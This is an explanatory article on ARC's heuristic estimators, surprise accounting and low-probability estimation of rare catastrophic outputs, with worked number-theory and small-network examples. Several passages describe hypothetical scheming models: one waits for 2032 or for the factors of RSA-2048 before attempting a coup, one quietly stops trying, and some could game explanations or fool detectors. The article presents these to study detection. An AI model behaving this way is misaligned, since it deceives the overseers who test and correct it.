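*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates such an estimate with twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. According to the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. How often x and x + 2 are both prime depends on how the two events are related, which is very hard to calculate. The *presumption of independence* is to treat them as unrelated until there is a reason not to, so the two probabilities multiply to 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

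This estimate should be corrected, because whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for larger primes lower the estimate. For both numbers to be prime, 3 must divide neither of them (unless one of them is 3 itself). The chance of that would be (2/3)² = 4/9 if the two were independent, but it is actually 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and for 7 it is 35/36. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250, compared with the actual number of 8,169.

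The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The presumption of independence gives this a probability of 1, since the expected number of pairs grows without limit, but this is not a proof. The conjecture still seems to be open. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported that the conjecture was the subject of a controversy over OpenAI and a related mathematical record in September.

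Some of the error in these estimates is due to chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected estimate is about 1.6 pairs and the actual count is four, which is a little unusual but not suspicious. The greater risk is that everyone has overlooked a relation, and the stated probability does not account for that risk. For example, the same argument applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, again with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

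### How corrections change an estimate

A *heuristic argument* supports an estimate without proving it, and people can revise it when they notice further structure. Christiano and his co-authors work through a series of such revisions for Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. They start by presuming that whether a number is a sum of two nth powers is unrelated to whether it is an nth power. For n = 4, the estimate then changes as follows:

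| What someone notices | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| Every multiple of a solution is also a solution | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers, and sums of them, are both more common at the low end of the relevant range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

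There is no solution, so the last two corrections, though valid, moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Checking a modest number of more small cases lowers the estimated chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

For cubes, the first estimate wrongly gave a probability of 1 that solutions exist. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops to 0.

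The method has also given a better prediction than Euler's. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions. The simple heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

To get a rough idea of how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

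### What a heuristic estimator has to do

ARC is looking for a program that would do for heuristic arguments what a proof checker such as Lean does for proofs. This program, called a *heuristic estimator* G, takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set Π of arguments about it, and outputs an estimate of Y, written G(Y; Π). It does not generate arguments itself, so the arguments it is given limit how good its estimate can be.

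*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the first of these digits is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and calculating that the second is 4 changes it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

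For a neural network, Y might be the average loss, and the arguments would be based on structure in the weights. The toy network that computes the gap between two numbers gives a small example. Suppose its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and we want the average of its squared output, (h₁ + h₂)² = h₁² + h₂² + 2h₁h₂. Each activation averages 1/6, and its square averages 1/12. If we presume that the activations are independent, h₁h₂ averages 1/36 and the estimate is 1/12 + 1/12 + 2/36 = 2/9. But the two neurons are never active together, so h₁h₂ is zero on every input. Adding this argument corrects the estimate to 1/6, which is exactly right.

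The 2022 paper lists six requirements for an estimator.

| Requirement | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY; Π) = a·G(X; Π) + b·G(Y; Π) |
| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else is in Π |
| Irrelevant arguments | Adding one changes nothing |
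| Repetition and order | Neither affects the estimate |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY; Π) = G(X; Π)·G(Y; Π) if nothing in Π relates X to Y |

These requirements are easy to violate. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates sum to 2, although the four quantities must sum to 1. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

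### Misleading arguments and conflicting ones

The list does not require every argument to improve the estimate, because no estimator could meet that requirement. In the square-root example, the first calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78.

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can distort the estimate much more. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. An adversary who truthfully revealed only those nine would raise the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. This matters for alignment because a person or an automatic search has to choose the arguments about a neural network.

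Estimators also need a way to combine arguments that give different estimates. One test case in the 2024 paper is the *permanent* of a grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, so for the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) it is 4 + 6 = 10. An estimate based on the row totals gives 10.5, one based on the column totals gives 12, and one based on the grand total alone gives 12.5. Applying the presumption of independence again suggests combining them as 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is within 1% of the exact value.

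The difficulty is finding a general rule that would recommend this. Christiano and colleagues proposed that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, just as a sensible forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π, this suggests the condition

G(G(Y; Π); Π′) = G(Y; Π′)

In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 after seeing only the first digit, and the estimator should expect its estimate after seeing the second to be 90.5 as well. This condition is called *iterated estimation*. A stronger condition, *error orthogonality*, also requires the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities.

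Both conditions have drawbacks. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case for nested estimates, without improving the estimator at anything else. The conditions also concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they provide little guidance on what it should do with simple inputs.

The paper therefore explored requiring errors to average out over a whole population of similar problems. For products of correlated random variables, it showed that calculating the best linear combination of estimates is computationally intractable in general. For the permanent, the standard statistical method of combining estimates sometimes gave a negative answer for a grid of positive numbers, while the sensible combination used above did not meet the requirement. The paper concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed and left finding a better one as an open problem.

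ARC knows what it wants an estimator to do but has not fully defined one. It can still make progress on particular networks without a full definition, as number theorists do on particular conjectures.

### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now usually calls the result of a heuristic argument a *mechanistic estimate*. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small trained networks with commentary, uses the term for an estimate made by reasoning deductively from a model's structure instead of generalising from samples.

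Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that "mechanistic estimate" has no clear definition. The working rule is that such an estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimate must not assume that they are correlated on others. The rule is this strict because Winer wants to prevent part of a model from misleading testers in the way a whole scheming model could.

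He also describes mechanistic methods as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire against you. A single neuron is too simple to produce deception, but interactions between neurons could produce it, so the pieces have to be independent as well as simple. This description conveys the purpose of the rule, but nobody could use it to settle a disputed case.

### Numbers with an even number of prime factors

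Winer's example of the difference asks how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The quantity to estimate is the average

S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

The share of numbers with an even count is then (1 + S)/2.

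Suppose we check 100 random numbers and find 56 with an even count and 44 with an odd one, so their λ values add up to 12. The sampling estimate is 12/100 = 0.12, which assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these.

For the mechanistic estimate, we start by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that the values are unrelated, so the default estimate of S is zero. Checking one value then gives us no information about the others. The 100 checked values sum to 12 and the expected sum of the rest is still zero, so the estimate is 12/2³⁰, or about 0.00000001. We can choose which values to check at random, as in sampling, and the method differs only in that we divide by 2³⁰ instead of 100.

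If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, S is typically about 1/√(2³⁰) ≈ 0.00003 away from zero. The default guess of zero is then about as accurate as an estimate from sampling a billion numbers.

But the mechanistic estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose the question were about *divisors* instead of prime factors. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for 12, except that a square number has one divisor that pairs with itself. Nearly every number therefore has an even number of divisors, and the average would be 0.99994. A few samples would make this obvious, but a mechanistic estimate that assumed even and odd counts were equally likely would stay close to zero until someone supplied the argument about pairs. That argument would make the estimate exact. Sampling can show that an explanation is missing without providing it.

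Winer wrote that mathematicians had proved his first assumption, that λ averages zero. The second, that its values are uncorrelated, was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it with Claude's help. He announced the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code, on 20 November 2026 (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Two Lean organisations endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

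The proof bounds how fast the sum can grow. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, the sum of λ(i) up to N has absolute value at most C·N^(1/2 + ε), where C depends on ε but not on N. The positive and negative values therefore cancel almost as well as coin flips would. Because C is unspecified, this gives no numerical bound at N = 2³⁰, but a computer can add up that many terms.

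Winer's remark was right about the sum but too strong about independence, because a small running total does not establish that the values are independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on has a running total that never exceeds 1, yet each value determines the next. The values of λ are not fully independent either, since doubling a number adds one prime factor and so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). The Chowla conjecture includes the claim that neighbouring values such as λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are uncorrelated on average, but the Riemann hypothesis is not known to imply this.

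This example still supports heuristic reasoning, because treating λ as a series of coin flips gives the right growth rate for the sum in one line, while the first proof of that rate took 17 million lines.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

A mechanistic estimate could be accurate by luck, or because its author adjusted it to fit the known answer. ARC's *surprise accounting* is a way of scoring explanations that penalises both. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so one fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The score for an explanation is

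total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. Explanations with a lower total are better.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them.

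| Explanation | Within the explanation | Left in the behaviour | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other, so one half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

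The explanation in the last row is a proof, but a good explanation does not have to be one. If the circuit were a well-designed scrambling function, the best available explanation might be to treat its output as random.

The AlgZoo work applies the same accounting to a trained network with ten weights. The network reads two numbers in sequence and must identify the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. Two weights feed each new number into two neurons, four carry the neurons' previous activations forward, and four turn the final activations into a score for each position. When the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, the network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

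ARC first rewrote the network in an equivalent standard form, which adds no surprise. Because the neurons use the ReLU function, the possible inputs divide into six regions, and in each one the difference between the two scores is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ for some positive numbers a₁ and a₂. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as either a₁ or a₂, depending on the region, is the larger. In the other two, x₁ and x₂ can be almost equal, so a₁ and a₂ have to be almost equal too.

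| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₁ and a₂ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₁ and a₂ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last check accounts for over half of the total because two unrelated numbers would agree this closely only about once in 2¹¹ times, and the agreement occurs in both regions. The network makes mistakes only when the inputs are so nearly equal that the remaining mismatch matters, which happens for about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The surprise left in the behaviour is roughly zero.

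ARC also used the analysis to write a perfect version of the network by hand. After this network processes both numbers, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the same pair as in the toy gap network.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that training used to select it. For this network, it considers 40 bits a plausible match, since training probably had to make a₁ and a₂ nearly equal. This is reasonable, but nobody measured the optimisation independently. The count also depends on the default assumptions. ARC counts one bit for each sign because it assumes plus and minus were equally likely, and a different assumption would change the total.

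Going through the regions one at a time would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is the most information that training could have stored in them.

### Explanations as large as the network

Surprise accounting does not require an explanation to be short or readable. If a network has memorised a million unrelated facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless someone finds one with less total surprise. A model with trillions of weights may have learned so much that any full explanation of it would be about as large as the model.

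ARC's idea is to find such explanations by gradient descent rather than write them by hand. It would start with a generic explanation that has its own adjustable parameters, and set them to minimise the total surprise, probably while the model itself is training. The result would be another huge collection of numbers. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that he wants an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding" and expects to use more computing power on larger models rather than ever discard detail. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

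A commenter asked what anyone could do with ARC's explanation of a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero if the explanation were unreadable. Traditional interpretability, by contrast, would aim for a chess-playing algorithm that people can follow.

Christiano replied that the explanation should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. This prediction also requires an explanation of the opponent. The explanation of the program should help people find positions in which it plays badly, by identifying what its good play depends on and looking for positions where that condition fails. It would not enable anyone to teach a person the rules of chess.

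Now suppose the program sometimes decides not to play well. Christiano said that no output of the system would ever contain the word "trying", but if trying helps the program win, a good explanation has to include the mechanism behind it. The estimated chance of winning then falls when that mechanism is inactive. The estimate might be 90% for most even positions against a weak opponent, but 20% for a few that look just as good. A developer would learn that something was wrong in those positions without playing any of them.

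A low estimate alone would not show whether the program had stopped trying or had a gap in its skill. The developer could investigate further, or train the program until the estimate went up. Christiano expects to use the same approach for attempts to take over. Developers could estimate the probability that a thorough investigation would find something horribly wrong, rather than ask whether the model is plotting. This probability should rise sharply when an attempt begins, although he acknowledges that it would not if the model could also deceive the investigators.

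### Trusting what nobody can read

The obvious objection is that people cannot check an explanation they cannot read. If the explanation of why a model is safe consists of a trillion numbers, the developer seems to be left with a second black box in addition to the model.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly answers the concern that people may be unable to read these explanations. It was 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, but mathematicians could accept it without reading it all because a much simpler program had checked every step. ARC similarly hopes that people can understand the estimator and leave the arguments to the machine. Readability is also a weaker guarantee of correctness than it seems, since interpretability researchers have produced plausible, readable accounts of networks with random weights.

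However, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a valid proof remains valid whatever else is true. Nobody has a heuristic estimator that meets even the basic requirements, and the square-root example shows how someone can mislead a sensible estimator by selecting which true arguments to give it. A low total surprise protects against explanations adjusted to fit the answer, but not against important structure that nobody has pointed out.

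Developers could instead judge the method by its results. An estimate is a number, so they can compare it with the result of sampling wherever sampling works. They can also plant failures in test networks to see whether the estimates reveal them. For the rare or disguised failures that matter most, though, they would have to assume that the method works as well as it did in the cases they had checked. ARC's rule forbids this kind of inference within a network, but it is more defensible when applied to a method than to a model, because the model might be deceptive.

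Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanation too. Christiano replied that a loss based on a mechanistic estimate could penalise the way the model reaches its outputs if that would lead to bad behaviour outside training, which a loss based only on training behaviour could not do. He added that ARC would analyse any estimation algorithm on the assumption that a scheming model was trying to defeat it. Christiano was describing what a good enough estimator would achieve, but ARC cannot carry out that analysis until it has an algorithm.

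## Estimating failures too rare to see in tests

ARC can find out whether its approach is useful without a complete heuristic estimator. It can start by trying to estimate a single number, the probability that a model does something catastrophic, when the failure is too rare to appear in any practical test. This problem is called *low probability estimation*.

### A detector, an adversary and a model

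ARC proposes a training scheme with three parts. A *catastrophe detector* C examines an output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. An adversary chooses an input distribution D. Both sides work on the same quantity,

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

which is the probability that M produces a catastrophic output on an input from D. The adversary changes D to raise this probability, and the developer trains M to lower it. In ordinary adversarial training, a red team (people or programs that attack the model) has to find a particular input that makes the model fail. Here the adversary only needs a distribution on which failure has some chance of happening.

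The detector could be a group of AI models that investigate each output at length. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests using a weaker but trusted model, which could question M about its proposals and run experiments to check the answers. These investigations would be too slow to run on every output after release, so the developer would use the detector in training. A much smarter model might fool the detector, which is a separate problem.

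Sampling provides almost no useful information for this scheme when failures are rare. If each training step is limited to 10,000 runs of M and C, the estimate for a failure with probability one in a billion will almost always be exactly zero. It would also be zero if the true probability were 10⁻²⁰, so neither the adversary nor the developer could tell which change would help.

A distribution shift can make such rare failures common. Estimating their probability could also expose a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well whenever it thinks it might be under test. Such a model will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. ARC argues that an honest model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated, while a schemer would take one deliberately whenever it thought it was the right time. If so, even a rough estimate could distinguish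 a schemer from an honest model.

### Three conditions at once

ARC's simplest example shows how structure could help. Suppose we analyse C and find that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. We also analyse M and D and find that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one such failure would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition would take only about a million, or three million in total.

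Three million samples is a bare minimum, since the million samples for each condition would contain only one success on average. To estimate each probability to within about 10%, we would need about 100 successes per condition, or 300 million samples in total. That is still about three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

The saving in samples depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The samples would probably reveal a mistake that large, because every success would satisfy all three conditions. But a weaker dependence could raise the joint probability to 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate, without being detectable in 300 million samples.

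In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) applied the idea to a scheming model. On every input, the model checks whether it is 2032 yet, and it behaves well until it concludes that it is. A red team could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. With a good estimator, the red team could randomly choose any details it was unsure of, such as the president's name. Suppose the model checks six details and a random choice gets each one right 1% of the time. One forged document in a trillion would then make the model misbehave. Nobody would find that document by sampling, but an analysis of the model might find the six checks and what happens when all of them pass. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour.

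### A test on small language models

Nobody has an estimator that can do this for a capable model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared much simpler methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers trained on web text and Python code. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, it used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token.

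Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions over sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, with the random tokens drawn independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another Python tokens ending in a colon, and another capital letters and punctuation after the words "He screamed" or "She screamed". Others used English words or Spanish text. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

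To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) samples. With that budget, naive sampling would produce even the most likely targets less than once each on average.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, which makes the target more common, and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, an input x that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, suppose the model outputs the target exactly when the input contains a certain word, which one in a million inputs from p do. If q raises that probability to a half, about half the samples produce the target, and each of those counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶. A few dozen samples are then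 enough for the average over all samples to be close to the correct value, 10⁻⁶.

Wu and Hilton chose q in two ways. One, *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS), samples the token at each position independently. It draws a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the model's score for the target. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the estimated increase and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens with larger s, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It repeats this for 256 batches and averages the estimates.

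*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs. Each step proposes changing one token, favouring replacements that should raise the target's score. A rule for accepting or rejecting proposals ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to p(x)·exp(score/T). The method discards the early steps and reweights the rest. Because it scores whole inputs, it can find combinations that ITGIS would miss, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match.

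The other methods use *activation extrapolation*, which does not require finding a single input that produces the target. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) is the closest to ARC's ideas, since it relies on a presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the last step, which converts them into a score for every token.
2. Rescale the activations so that different directions are uncorrelated, and find the shortest vector that would make the target the top choice.
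3. Split each recorded set of activations into a part *a* along that vector's direction and a remainder *b*.
4. Treat *a* and *b* as independent, combine every *a* with every *b*, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

This yields about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and sorting the values of *a* lets a computer count the hits without checking every pair. The benefit depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In the idealised case where they contribute equally, detecting a target whose probability is p takes about 1/√p samples, or about 32,000 if p is one in a billion. If only *a* matters, the method is no better than naive sampling.

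*Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) is a simpler baseline. It measures how far the target's score is below the top score on each input, and treats this gap as normally distributed to estimate how often it would reach zero.

### Importance sampling won

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other targets.

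| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess (equivalent to naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

QLD, the method closest to ARC's ideas, did worse overall than both kinds of importance sampling on all three models, though all three methods beat naive sampling. It came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish text. Giving it many more samples helped at first, but its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling. The main problem was therefore the assumption that *a* and *b* are independent, which more samples cannot fix.

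This is stronger evidence against QLD than against ARC's programme. QLD uses only the final layer of activations, so it cannot find anything like the six checks in the 2032 example. It also takes the values of *a* and *b* from samples, which breaks ARC's rule against generalising from them. But ARC had no better method to enter. A year later, Hilton acknowledged that black-box methods still performed better, and that ARC had not shown it could match sampling on realistic transformers. ARC had by then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

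Wu and Hilton give two reasons to keep working on methods that estimate the probability of a rare output without finding inputs that produce it. First, importance sampling has to find such inputs, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as 256 random bits gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needs no bad inputs would give them a new way to make rare failures rarer.

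The experiment was also far from the intended use. Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. A dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens and use outside tools. Hilton agreed with a questioner that a practical method would have to handle all of this, and called the prospect "kind of scarily ambitious".

### Later work on language models

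Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and distributions. They objected to Wu and Hilton's adjustment of the estimates because fitting its formula requires the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real rare failure would not know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest targets.

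Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method fits a distribution to the model's final activations and draws a population of points from it. At each stage it discards the points furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that stage's cutoff. It then estimates the event's probability by multiplying the shares of points that survived each stage.

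The ranking depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer worried about catastrophe, but developers could never show that a model is safe with a method that always overestimates.

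These results suggest that importance sampling led in 2024 partly because the adjustment replaced its zero estimates with reasonable guesses. They support working with activations more than they support ARC's particular approach, because the new method extrapolates from a distribution fitted to samples. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The true probabilities of the rarest targets are also uncertain, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples.

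Importance sampling has meanwhile moved closer to practical use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied how often a model gives a harmful reply when it answers the same prompt many times. According to Parulekar and Liu, the team steers the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, samples replies from that version, and reweights them to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. This takes far fewer samples than running the original model, though it still relies on producing the harmful replies. It also works on complete replies, which ARC's methods do not yet do.

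### Correlations the model may not know about

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thinks the 2024 experiment was worth doing but calls it a negative result for ARC's methods. In an essay also titled *Low Probability Estimation*, he argues that the problem would remain very hard even with better methods.

Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may be more likely to write untrue ones. If the properties always occurred together, the probability would be 25 million times higher. The true value depends on the people writing the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the weights might not reveal it.

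ARC answers that an estimate only has to account for what the model has learned. If the model has learned that the properties occur together, the explanation should include that fact. If it has not, ARC does not expect the estimate to account for it.

This is a reasonable standard for deliberate failures. A scheming model that is waiting for an opportunity probably has some estimate of when it will come, and that estimate should affect its computation. But if a model fails by accident, there is no particular reason for its computation to reflect how often users will trigger the failure. Matolcsi concludes that the method would not be much use for forecasting ordinary misbehaviour.

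He also says that, after more than a year at ARC, he still could not explain the meaning of "what the model knows". If it means the schemer's own estimate of when its opportunity will come, the task is to extract a belief the model wants to hide. He does not see how calculating probabilities over a whole distribution of inputs would help with that, since the belief appears when the model is planning.

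### Finding the right distribution

The adversary has to describe a distribution of realistic inputs and predict that the model might fail on it, without being able to name one input that would cause a failure. Matolcsi doubts this is feasible.

Hilton proposes randomising the uncertain details, as with the forged newspapers. Any procedure that turns random numbers into test inputs, including an AI system that rewrites ordinary prompts, defines a distribution. So red teams already have distributions, and an estimator would calculate their chance of success even if they had not yet succeeded. This makes the problem easier, but the red team still has to guess that the date matters. If an AI system writes the inputs, the estimator also has to analyse that system, which may be as complicated as the model under test.

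Adding more randomness is not enough, because a uniform distribution over all strings of text includes every dangerous input but puts nearly all of its probability on gibberish. ARC acknowledges that failures on such a distribution may be unrealistic and may represent few of the failures that would happen in practice.

### Training against a flawed estimate

A developer could train a model to lower the estimate without trusting its exact value. Matolcsi thinks this is promising, and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. But the training might exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and the estimator detects only the first. Training could reduce the estimate to 10⁻¹² while the probability of the second failure stayed at 10⁻⁹ or rose, because nothing penalises it.

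ARC gives an example of how an estimator can underestimate a probability. Let h be a complicated function that looks random and returns 0 or 1 about equally often. The first layer of a network calculates h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. But an estimator that models one layer at a time discards the link between the first result and x, treats the two results as independent coin flips, and estimates the probability of a 1 as ½. If a catastrophe required 20 such checks to pass, each with a different function, the estimate would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even though the catastrophe was certain to happen.

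An estimator that recognised the repeated calculation would get this right, and ARC considers modelling one layer at a time fundamentally flawed for this reason. ARC also accepts that no efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network. The general problem is at least NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. ARC hopes to do better on trained networks by following the training process and using the same information that selected the weights.

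ARC can reply that its estimates only have to distinguish a schemer from an honest model, and the gap between them might be enormous. Such a gap would leave room for large random errors, but less room for errors that training selects for. Matolcsi doubts that even rough estimates are possible for realistic behaviour. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could end that way that he sees no way to add up their probabilities.

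### A trigger nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody is known to have found those primes. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it sees them, then attempts a coup. The model could check any proposed factors with a single multiplication, so a developer could not trigger the coup with wrong ones. If someone eventually factorised the number and the model saw the primes, it would attempt the coup.

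A distribution over primes of the right size would produce one of the two factors about once in 10³⁰⁵ samples. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁵, far too small to affect training. Matolcsi says ARC recognises the problem but has not proposed a solution.

ARC suggests letting the adversary use distributions that nobody can sample from, such as Hilton's example of all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. The adversary could then specify "documents that contain the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. On that distribution the model's check always passes, so the estimated probability of a coup should be close to 1, and the developer could train the model to lower it. This answers the claim that no distribution can make the trigger likely, but nobody has an estimator that can work with such a description.

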